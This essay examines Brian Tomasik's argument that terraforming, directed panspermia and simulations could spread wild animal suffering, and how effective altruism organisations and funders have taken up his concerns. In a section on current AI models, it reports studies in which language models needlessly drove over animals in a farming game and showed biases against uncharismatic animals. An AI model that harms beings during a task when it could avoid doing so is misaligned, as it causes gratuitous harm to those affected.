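Terraforming may also come too late to matter. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, says it would take at least thousands of years, whereas human-level digital intelligence should take a few hundred at most and would not need air or soil. A commenter on *Wild animal welfare in the far future*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, expects little terraforming because O'Neill cylinders, which are large rotating habitats in space, would be easier to build. The commenter thinks this would mostly avoid adding vertebrates. Cylinders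 with farmland might still add mites, because they would contain soil.

### Seeding lifeless planets

Directed panspermia means sending microbes to lifeless planets so that life may evolve there. The chemist Michael Mautner, in *Life-Centered Ethics, and the Human Future in Space* (2009), defends it with what he calls panbiotic ethics, which aims to maximize life wherever it can exist. He measures life as biomass added up over time, in kilogram-years. By his estimate, carbon-rich asteroids could support thousands of trillions of people, and habitats around other stars could multiply the amount of life by ten billion. Besides microbes, he would send hardy plant spores and the cysts of microscopic animals to speed up evolution.

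Mautner argues that the purpose of life is to survive and reproduce, because all organisms behave as if it were, and that people share this purpose because they are alive. Tomasik replies that "the purpose of life" can mean either what living things collectively tend to do or what a person decides is worth doing, and that the first does not settle the second. He is right, since a couple who use contraception are not mistaken about their purpose just because organisms tend to reproduce.

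Mautner writes that the quality of future life "also matters", and that people may wish to maximize conscious life in particular. But his measure does not include quality. A tonne of nematodes alive for a year adds 1,000 kilogram-years, the same as a tonne of people.

Seeding a planet would cause suffering only if the microbes survived the journey, took hold and eventually evolved into sentient animals, which took billions of years on Earth. Mautner's animal cysts could make that time much shorter. Tomasik suspects that panspermia is a bigger long-term problem than terraforming. He also thinks people are more likely to spread wild animal suffering to other planets than to relieve any that exists there, partly because small capsules of life are easier to send than probes that could help. But he thinks a civilization able to seed the galaxy would probably send machines that copy themselves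 as well as microbes, and he expects the machines to be far more numerous.

Sivula (2022), in *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia*, starts with a case for seeding other planets with life. Earth can support life for another 1 to 3.5 billion years, while some small stars will shine for trillions. Life may be rare in the galaxy, many people think a world with life is better than one without, and humanity may destroy itself before it sends any life elsewhere. These premises suggest a duty to seed other planets, perhaps within this century. Sivula adds that people who are unsure whether extra life has value should still lean towards seeding, because the worst result would be wasted money.

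That last argument fails if seeding could fill a planet with suffering, and Sivula takes this objection seriously. He concludes that the case for seeding would be robust if people were confident enough that life is rare in the galaxy, that the mission would not seriously threaten existing life, and that suffering would probably not dominate on the new planet. Engineers might meet the second condition by choosing very young planets, or planets where oxygen has prevented life from starting. He thinks the third is harder to meet, and wants humanity to abstain from seeding until research settles it. That could take a long time, since biologists cannot yet say whether suffering dominates on Earth.

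Gary O'Brien (2021), in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation*, argues that a mission to seed another planet with life would probably have negative value if sentient animals evolved there. He thinks natural selection makes suffering common on Earth and would predictably do the same on a seeded planet. He also argues that creators, like parents, have duties to the sentient beings they create, and that people who send microbes to another star cannot carry out those duties. This second argument does not require adding up pleasures and pains. It works well against panspermia but less well against terraforming Mars, where settlers would live close enough to the animals to help some of them.

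### A case that does not need net negative lives

A more recent paper, *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that most wild animals' lives are net negative. It argues that creating a new biosphere would not be in the interests of the animals that would live there, but takes no position on whether anyone can build one.

One common reply is that anyone who opposes creating wildlife on Mars must also want to destroy it on Earth. The paper compares creating that wildlife with conceiving a child one intends to abandon, which most people would condemn without thinking they must also support killing orphans. Animals that already exist mostly try to avoid death, an interest that animals nobody has created don't have. Tomasik thinks fewer wild animals on Earth would usually be better, but someone can reject that view and still oppose new biospheres.

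O'Brien also questions whether "more pleasure than suffering" is enough to justify creating animals. Many people think parents should expect more for a child than a life that is barely good, and O'Brien likewise thinks creators should give their creatures a reasonable chance of flourishing. A planet of bullfrogs would fail that test because most tadpoles die young, even if the few survivors were happy enough to outweigh those deaths. Humanity can also wait and seed a planet later, but once life has spread across one, there may be no way to remove it.

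*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* is less convincing about why suffering would be common. It argues that natural selection favours pain because punishment steers behaviour better than reward, and that missing a reward hurts while avoiding a punishment usually brings little enjoyment. But relief can be very enjoyable, and Groff and Ng's corrected model did not settle whether suffering outweighs enjoyment. Still, the paper's case needs only a substantial risk of severe suffering, which the evidence from Earth easily supports. The paper leaves open whether benefits to people could outweigh the harm to animals. Its reasoning would also count against planting forests in deserts or Antarctica.

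Someone can also reach this conclusion through risk aversion. *Transformative AI and wild animals* gives its author's personal view, which does not assume that wild lives are net negative but is still averse to the risk of spreading life to other planets.

### Animals inside computers

Tomasik's third route is simulation. He imagines nature lovers building a virtual Earth, with animals whose digital brains are realistic enough for them to suffer when a predator eats them. Other simulated animals might be scenery, such as an insect caught in a web in a virtual living room, or monsters for players to fight. Biologists might run large simulations to study evolution, and some environmentalists might want a simulated wilderness for its own sake. A superintelligence might also simulate evolution on many kinds of planets to learn what aliens it could meet.

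Simulated animals could suffer only if a computer program can feel, which nobody knows, and if their designers gave them whatever inner workings feeling requires. A wounded monster in a game only has to look hurt, which simple animation can already achieve, but a scientist studying how pain evolved may need to simulate the mechanism itself. A simulated animal therefore seems more likely to suffer in research than in a game, though games could contain many more animals.

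Dawn Drescher (2026), in *Welfare Biology and AI*, calculated how much computation it would take to simulate the last 500 million years of evolution. Drescher, who used to work for what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk, assumes a superintelligence with a Dyson swarm, a vast set of solar collectors around the sun. She estimates that all living animals have about 10^25 neurons in total at any moment. Over 500 million years, or 1.6 × 10^16 seconds, that is roughly 10^41 neuron-seconds. Modeling a neuron in detail takes about 10^7 operations per second, so simulating the whole period would take about 10^48 operations.

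At 10^42 operations per second, the swarm would finish in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Drescher writes "3 weeks", and her less rounded inputs give about 18 days. She notes that evolution depends heavily on luck, so a researcher would want many runs. A million runs would take about 50,000 years and contain as much animal life as 500 trillion years on Earth. With Eukaryote Writes Blog's total of 10^23 to 10^24 neurons, each run would shorten to between four hours and two days.

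These numbers assume that the simulator models every animal in neural detail, and Drescher presents them as the high end. If a superintelligence only wanted to know what values intelligent species develop, it could model a few thousand individuals closely and fill in everything else with statistics. The simulation might then contain no more suffering than Earth does now, and possibly less. Most of the neurons in her total belong to nematodes and arthropods, the animals a simulator would have most reason to simplify to save computing power. Greater detail also quickly increases computing time, and a single run that modelled molecules would take about 30 million years.

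### If most future minds are not animals

If the future is mostly digital, wild animals may account for little of its suffering, even if people simulate many of them. The researcher Jacy Reese Anthis has argued that farmed animals are a better analogy than wild animals for most far-future suffering. A farmed animal exists because somebody wants to use it, and the same would be true of most digital minds.

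Tomasik largely agrees. He expects terraforming and panspermia, if they happen at all, to be followed by a much longer artificial future, and says he discusses them partly because they are less strange and people already debate them. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* he also worries about "suffering subroutines", parts of a large AI system that learn from something close enough to pain to count as suffering. Companies might run huge numbers of them because they are useful. He still wants some advocates to work on suffering from natural processes, since large simulations could contain a lot of it.

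This concession weakens the fourth step of his case as a claim about wildlife. Opposing the introduction of animals to Mars would prevent only a small part of the suffering he fears. It might still get people used to the idea that anyone who creates minds must first ask how those minds will feel, which applies to digital workers as well as to mites. But advocates could make that argument directly about digital minds, and Tomasik offers no evidence that starting with wildlife works better.

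### Whether AI should come sooner

Tomasik hopes that future people and machines will use their power to prevent wild animal suffering, but he does not expect them to do so by default. In 2014, he wrote that many experts expected AI to surpass human intelligence within a few centuries. By late 2026, many forecasters expected it far sooner. If they are right, terraforming is even less likely to come before such AI, and people have much less time to influence what AI values.

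Tomasik estimates about a 70% chance that if humans or their successors colonize space, they will cause more suffering than they prevent. This estimate counts only suffering, and he accepts that happiness would plausibly increase too. Space settlers might prevent some suffering by helping wild animals on other planets, in what David Pearce called "cosmic rescue missions". But nobody has found any such animals, environmentalists might object to disturbing them, and few people may want to pay for the trip. Even if every reachable planet held suffering animals, Tomasik would expect colonization to add suffering overall, because life on a planet's surface uses a tiny fraction of its star's energy, and a civilization that captured the rest could run vastly more minds.

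Tomasik notes that if advanced AI mostly destroys the biosphere, its early arrival would mean fewer years of suffering in nature. But he expects AI to multiply suffering in other ways, so he calls its faster emergence "plausibly net bad". He estimates that each person prevents 14 million insect-years a year, but more people would probably bring advanced AI and space colonization sooner, which could cause far more suffering than they prevent among insects. He says faster AI would help if this world is a simulation that ends when space colonization begins and the number of such simulations is fixed, because reaching that point sooner would shorten the suffering on Earth.

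Whether AI would destroy the biosphere may depend more on its values than on its resource needs. Drescher cites a design by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg in which machines take Mercury apart over 31 years to build a Dyson swarm. If the swarm completely surrounded the sun, plants on Earth would stop growing and the surface would freeze within months. But a gap to let sunlight reach Earth would take up only about one part in 25,000 of the swarm's area. A superintelligence that cared even slightly about keeping wildlife could therefore do so with very little sacrifice, and any suffering among wild animals would continue.

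Tomasik does not advise people to try to stop AI or space settlement. He thinks somebody would probably go ahead anyway, and a movement fighting technology would become hated. He would rather have people concerned about suffering offer a bargain: they let others settle space in exchange for stronger safeguards against future suffering. He thinks there is a roughly 30% chance that colonization would reduce suffering by itself, and people concerned about suffering would benefit from the bargain even in that case.

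### How current AI models treat wild animals

Researchers have begun to test how AI models treat animals. In *HarvestBench*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) had nine language models drive tractors in a farming game. When an animal blocked the route, the model could drive over it without penalty or swerve around it, which usually used two units of fuel out of about 200. The models had enough fuel to bring in the whole harvest without killing anything. Over 7,201 decisions, the rate at which they drove over animals they encountered ranged from 0.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 98.8% for GPT-4o mini. The models almost never hit rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they understood the controls.

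All nine models killed wild animals, such as opossums and boars, more often than farm animals, such as pigs and chickens. If models had no such tendency, all nine would lean the same way by chance about 0.4% of the time. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the models were protecting the farmer's property more than the animals. When the instructions included moral conduct among the goals, five of the six reasoning models killed less than 6% of the time. Without that line, all six killed more than 84% of the time.

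Models' answers to questions differ from the earlier result. In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), models often accepted statements in favour of harming farmed animals but almost always refused when the statements were about cats, dogs or dolphins. These animals are popular and mostly not wildlife, so this finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier one. Faunalytics' *Assessing Artificial Intelligence For Animal Welfare Biases* describes a test with 4,350 questions in which models' answers also depended on how charismatic the animal was. The most harmful answers were about invertebrates such as silkworms. If future systems keep that bias, they will give the least weight to the animals that make up most of Tomasik's total.

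None of these tests measures whether a model would create wildlife where there is none. The nearest evidence is a sample answer in *AnimalHarmBench 2.0*, in which Claude Haiku chose to save a wild boar over a farmed pig because the boar's death would be a loss to its ecosystem. A model that values animals for their part in an ecosystem could use the same reasoning to justify building a new ecosystem on Mars, without considering what life would be like for the animals there.

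## What effective altruism took from the essays

Effective altruists took two concerns from Tomasik, one about vast suffering in the future and one about animals living in the wild now. He connects them in his essays, because he wants people to care about today's wildlife mainly so that their descendants don't create more wildlife. His readers mostly took up one concern or the other, in separate organisations.

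### From wildlife to s-risks

In 2013 Tomasik co-founded the Foundational Research Institute, which became the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2020. He has since advised it and a second group, the Center for Reducing Suffering. Both work on s-risks, risks of future suffering on a scale far beyond any that has existed on Earth.

Concern about wild animals leads easily to concern about s-risks, because the objection to creating animals that suffer applies equally to creating digital minds that suffer. Tomasik discussed simulations alongside terraforming in the 2009 essay, and within two years he was writing about suffering inside AI systems.

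Tomasik helped found the institute, but it is uncertain how much of the later research on s-risks would exist without him, since several colleagues shared his priorities.

### Who built the field

Tomasik wrote for years on Felicifia, an early forum for utilitarians, and helped start an online discussion group about wild animals. Peter Singer, who had once thought the subject too speculative for his books, said in 2023 that Tomasik, Horta and the philosopher Catia Faria had influenced his decision to cover it in *Animal Liberation Now*. Admirers in effective altruism say that Tomasik did perhaps more than anyone else to establish wild animal welfare as a field, which is a broader claim than the record supports.

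Ng has a stronger claim to the science than Tomasik, because he proposed welfare biology when Tomasik was still a child. Veit and Browning (2026), in *Extending Animal Welfare Science to Include Wild Animals*, list the three questions Ng set for it: which species are sentient, whether their good experiences outweigh the bad, and how people could improve their lives. They add that scientists almost entirely ignored his proposals. Tomasik brought the same questions to a new audience, though it included few biologists.

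Horta did much of the work of spreading the idea among academics and activists. He helped found Animal Ethics, which teaches animal advocates about wild animals and other neglected subjects. Abraham Rowe started Utility Farm in 2016, and Persis Eskander started Wild-Animal Suffering Research in 2017. The two groups merged in 2019 to form Wild Animal Initiative, now the largest organisation in the field. Tomasik founded none of these organisations. He may well have influenced Rowe and Eskander, but that is an inference from how widely effective altruists read him.

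### From persuasion to research

Tomasik's 2009 essay ends with a section headed "Activists Should Focus on Outreach". He wanted advocates to begin with people likely to be receptive, such as animal activists and academics. Nobody could yet redesign an ecosystem safely, but advocates could start spreading concern for wild animals immediately, and that concern might influence what later generations did with greater powers.

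Wild Animal Initiative puts science first. It conducts and funds academic research, and hopes to build a field that can eventually continue without its money. It reasons that nobody can tell whether an intervention helps most wild animals without a way to measure their welfare, which doesn't yet exist. Universities already have the laboratories and field sites, and wildlife managers listen to academics. In its early years the organisation asked ecologists to add welfare measures to studies they were already running, which was easier than asking them to adopt a new philosophy.

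Tomasik thinks most wild lives are net negative, so for him fewer births are usually good in themselves. Wild Animal Initiative treats the value of wild lives as an open question. It supports contraception for rats and mice, but the reason given in *Funding priorities for Wild Animal Initiative in 2026* is that anticoagulant poisons cause them intense, prolonged suffering. A city that poisons its rats has already decided to have fewer of them, so someone can favour contraception over poison without deciding whether a rat's life is worth living.

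Even this modest aim needs more research. Pilot projects have repeatedly failed to show that existing contraceptives work in the field, so the organisation wants to run a competition with a large prize for a better one.

Research has one clear advantage over outreach. If most wild animals turn out to have good lives, researchers' measurements will still be useful, but a campaign that persuaded people otherwise will have done harm. However, a scientist who joins the field for a grant may never come to share the concern about wild animal suffering, and somebody still has to persuade governments to act on the results.

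### Who pays, and for what

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave Wild Animal Initiative $3.5 million in 2021 and $6 million in 2023. By 2024 it was supplying about half of the group's annual budget. That summer Open Philanthropy's main donor, Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, stopped funding work on wild animals. Good Ventures said it was leaving a handful of "sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its yearly grants, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the work.

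Another foundation, the Navigation Fund, promised about $1 million to cover the second half of 2026. In *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape*, from late 2024, Wild Animal Initiative's director, Cameron Meyer Shorb, still thought the organization would probably have to cut its budget by 40%, to about $2.4 million, mostly by reducing grants to researchers. Its budget was instead $3.77 million in 2025, and its target for 2026 was $4.1 million. The Navigation Fund planned to decide in late 2026 whether to fund another year, and Meyer Shorb had thought another year of funding more likely than not.

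Good Ventures stopped funding work on wild animals and on other areas that interested Tomasik. A commenter under *An update from Good Ventures*, a forum post about the decision, listed invertebrates and digital minds among the other areas affected. In October 2025 Good Ventures became willing to fund work on digital minds again, but the announcement did not mention wild animals.

The field remains small. In *Five Wild Animal Welfare Organizations estimate $3-8M in room for additional funding* (2026), the five groups reported that they could use between $3.16 million and $8.23 million more in 2027. Wild Animal Initiative accounted for the largest share of that amount. Rethink Priorities, which coordinated the estimates, argued that the movement also needs groups that work on policy, pest control and public awareness.

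People disagree about whether the money is achieving anything. Animal Charity Evaluators, which advises donors, has recommended Wild Animal Initiative every year since 2020. In its 2025 review, Animal Charity Evaluators estimated that each $1 million produces about five completed grantee projects, four papers from them and one newly validated measure of welfare. It found the strategy convincing but could not reliably estimate how much suffering a dollar prevents, and saw little sign that researchers were widely using the new measures.

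A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum complained, in *Wild Animal Initiative: When does research become impact?*, that Wild Animal Initiative had no intervention, policy change or measurable improvement to show for several years and several million dollars, and no timetable for one. The organisation replied, in *Why hasn't WAI implemented interventions yet?*, that it had been trying to build a science, and that this science is at least several decades behind fields such as development economics. Meyer Shorb expects that it will be at least another five years before anyone can get good data on whether the field is on course to help animals.

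The reply explains the lack of results, but it also makes the strategy hard to test. The organisation said in 2026 that most of the projects it had funded had not yet published results, and that few had built on one another. It now plans a sequence of grants, first to find possible signs of welfare, then to check them, and finally to test interventions in the field. The first grants for field trials are due in 2027, which will give donors something more concrete to judge.

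### If advanced AI comes first

A strategy that takes decades is vulnerable to fast progress in AI. In April 2025 Mal Graham, the strategy director of Wild Animal Initiative, published its first study of what transformative AI would mean for wild animals. By this Graham meant AI that surpasses the most highly trained people. The study's dividing line is 20 years, about how long Graham expects the science to need before it regularly influences decisions. If transformative AI comes sooner, training more scientists becomes less valuable, since each could use many AI assistants.

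Graham still thought there was only a 5% chance that progress would speed up enough to make academic field-building a mistake. One reason is that the field needs legitimacy. Few decision-makers have heard of wild animal welfare, and better tools won't help animals if the people using them think the goal is absurd. Another is that AI will probably speed up modelling before robots can take blood samples from wild animals. Graham therefore suggested postponing some modelling and collecting more physiological data now, so that future AI has something reliable to work from.

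The study identifies four challenges with clear lessons for the field: space exploration, AI with bad values, making good use of abundance, and unforeseen events. Graham warns that telling an AI to care about wild animals could backfire if it protected their autonomy at the expense of their wellbeing. On abundance, the worry is that scientists who dislike AI will refuse tools that could help animals.

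The study comes closest to Tomasik on space exploration. Graham calls the spread of animals to other planets "extremely bad", because nobody knows how to ensure that they would live good lives. A colleague worries more about settling Mars than Venus, because settlers on Venus would probably live in stations in the atmosphere, where they would have less reason to keep live animals. But Graham thinks no existing organisation is well placed to work on this, because the subject "makes you sound really weird" and most of them are trying to show that caring about wild animals is normal. As a result, work on Tomasik's first priority has fallen mainly to a few philosophers and people who write online.

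Short timelines also strengthen the case for outreach. Graham argues that if large-scale interventions may be only years away, people need to hear about the subject sooner, and disputes with conservationists and animal rights advocates become more urgent. The study did not commit Wild Animal Initiative to a view on when transformative AI will arrive.

### Twenty-eight things to try

Rethink Priorities' *A landscape analysis of wild animal welfare* surveyed five organisations in 2024. According to Faunalytics' *Understanding The Wild Animal Welfare Movement*, none was funding or carrying out direct measures to help wild animals, apart from some grants by Animal Charity Evaluators. The organisations feared that hasty action would backfire.

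Rethink Priorities then looked for measures that might be ready within about ten years. Fischer (2026) and his colleague William McAuliffe described the result in *A Database of Near-Term Interventions for Wild Animals*. The database covers 28 interventions, including contraception for pigeons and sex pheromones that stop moths in rice fields from finding mates. Researchers had 20 hours for each short report, and review brought the total to about 30. Fischer and McAuliffe observed that everyone could find an intervention to support, but no single one suited every set of values. For example, pigeon contraception could win allies in city governments but might make some animals worse off.

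Some of the reports contradict common assumptions. The one on neonicotinoids, a class of insecticide, concluded that banning seeds treated with them might do more harm than good, because insects that escape the poison may die more slowly from parasites. Another, on clearing blocked culverts so that fish can migrate, reached no conclusion about whether this would help, since many of the fish eat one another.

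The scores also lean towards Tomasik's view because Rethink Priorities did not assess the risk that an intervention might prevent good lives or shorten them. Fischer and McAuliffe acknowledge this, and note that people who prioritise wild animals tend to be pessimistic about those animals' lives. Anyone who thinks many wild lives are good would therefore have reason to give lower scores to measures that prevent births.

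Screwworm suppression depends less on that judgement. The New World screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the open wounds of warm-blooded animals, and its larvae eat the living tissue. The US Geological Survey's *Annotated Bibliography of Scientific Research on New World Screwworm* (2026) recounts that the United States eradicated the fly in 1966, but that it has been moving north again from South America. Officials have confirmed cases in Texas and New Mexico, according to WCS's *Screwworm Fight Must Include Wildlife Surveillance*. They are releasing sterile males, which mate with wild females but produce no offspring. Screwworm Free Future's *Launching Screwworm-Free Future* announced a volunteer group that wants South American governments to eradicate the fly there too.

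The database's report on screwworm estimates that 1 to 4% of warm-blooded wild animals in affected regions are infested at any time, and that nearly all of them die, about 14 days after the fly lays its eggs. At that death rate, a 1% infestation rate means that screwworm kills about a quarter of the population every year, and a 4% rate means that it kills slightly more animals each year than are alive at any time. That is hard to believe of deer or tapirs, so probably fewer animals are infested or more of them recover. The suffering could still be enormous at a tenth of the estimate.

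Sceptics reply that an animal saved from screwworm will die of something else, possibly also painful, and that healthier cattle could encourage ranchers to clear more rainforest. Some also count the welfare of the flies, whose lives may be good. Eradication would at least be reversible, because people can freeze the larvae and revive them decades later. It would not directly help the mites and nematodes that make up most of Tomasik's totals. But people can support it without believing that most wild lives are bad, since hardly anyone thinks an animal is better off being eaten alive for days.

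### Whether the ideas did harm

Some critics reject the ideas outright. In *National Review* in 2014, the conservative writer Wesley J. Smith objected that Tomasik gives too much moral weight to insects that may not feel anything. Another complaint is that effective altruism loses money and goodwill by being associated with such ideas.

Moskovitz came close to saying this in the discussion under *An update from Good Ventures*. He had long considered whether to fund insect welfare instead of helping chickens, cows or pigs, and was still unconvinced. He would have preferred a donor who felt strongly about it to take over. He saw the movement becoming "less and less appealing to other funders" as grants spread into more areas of this kind, and he believed the two were related. Meyer Shorb's understanding was that the Navigation Fund had not listed the charities it rescued because at least one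 of them thought being named would hurt its reputation.

These are signs of embarrassment, but they don't show how much support effective altruism lost because of the ideas. The movement also lost its second-largest source of money in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, which gave other donors a separate reason to stay away. One commenter replied that talk of an AI apocalypse had hurt the movement's image more than helping animals had, but later retracted the comment as unkind.

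The reception of Wild Animal Initiative is better evidence that the subject need not put people off. In 2025 about a third of a British animal welfare conference dealt with wild animals, and a biology journal has invited the organisation's researchers to edit a special issue. Animal Charity Evaluators also reports that New York University won mainstream funding for a project on wild animals by stressing its benefits for the environment and public health. But these scientists were responding to a version of the subject that does not assume most wild lives are bad, so their interest is weak evidence of how they would receive Tomasik's conclusion.

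The ideas could also harm animal advocacy by making its results look unknowable. One defender of Wild Animal Initiative, who has worked there, argues that nobody can say whether cultivated meat or vegan campaigns do good overall until ecologists learn how the resulting changes in land use affect wild animals. This turns Tomasik's argument about habitats into a case for research. If donors applied the defender's argument strictly, they would have a reason to withhold money for decades from campaigns against factory farming. The defender remains vegan and still donates to those campaigns.
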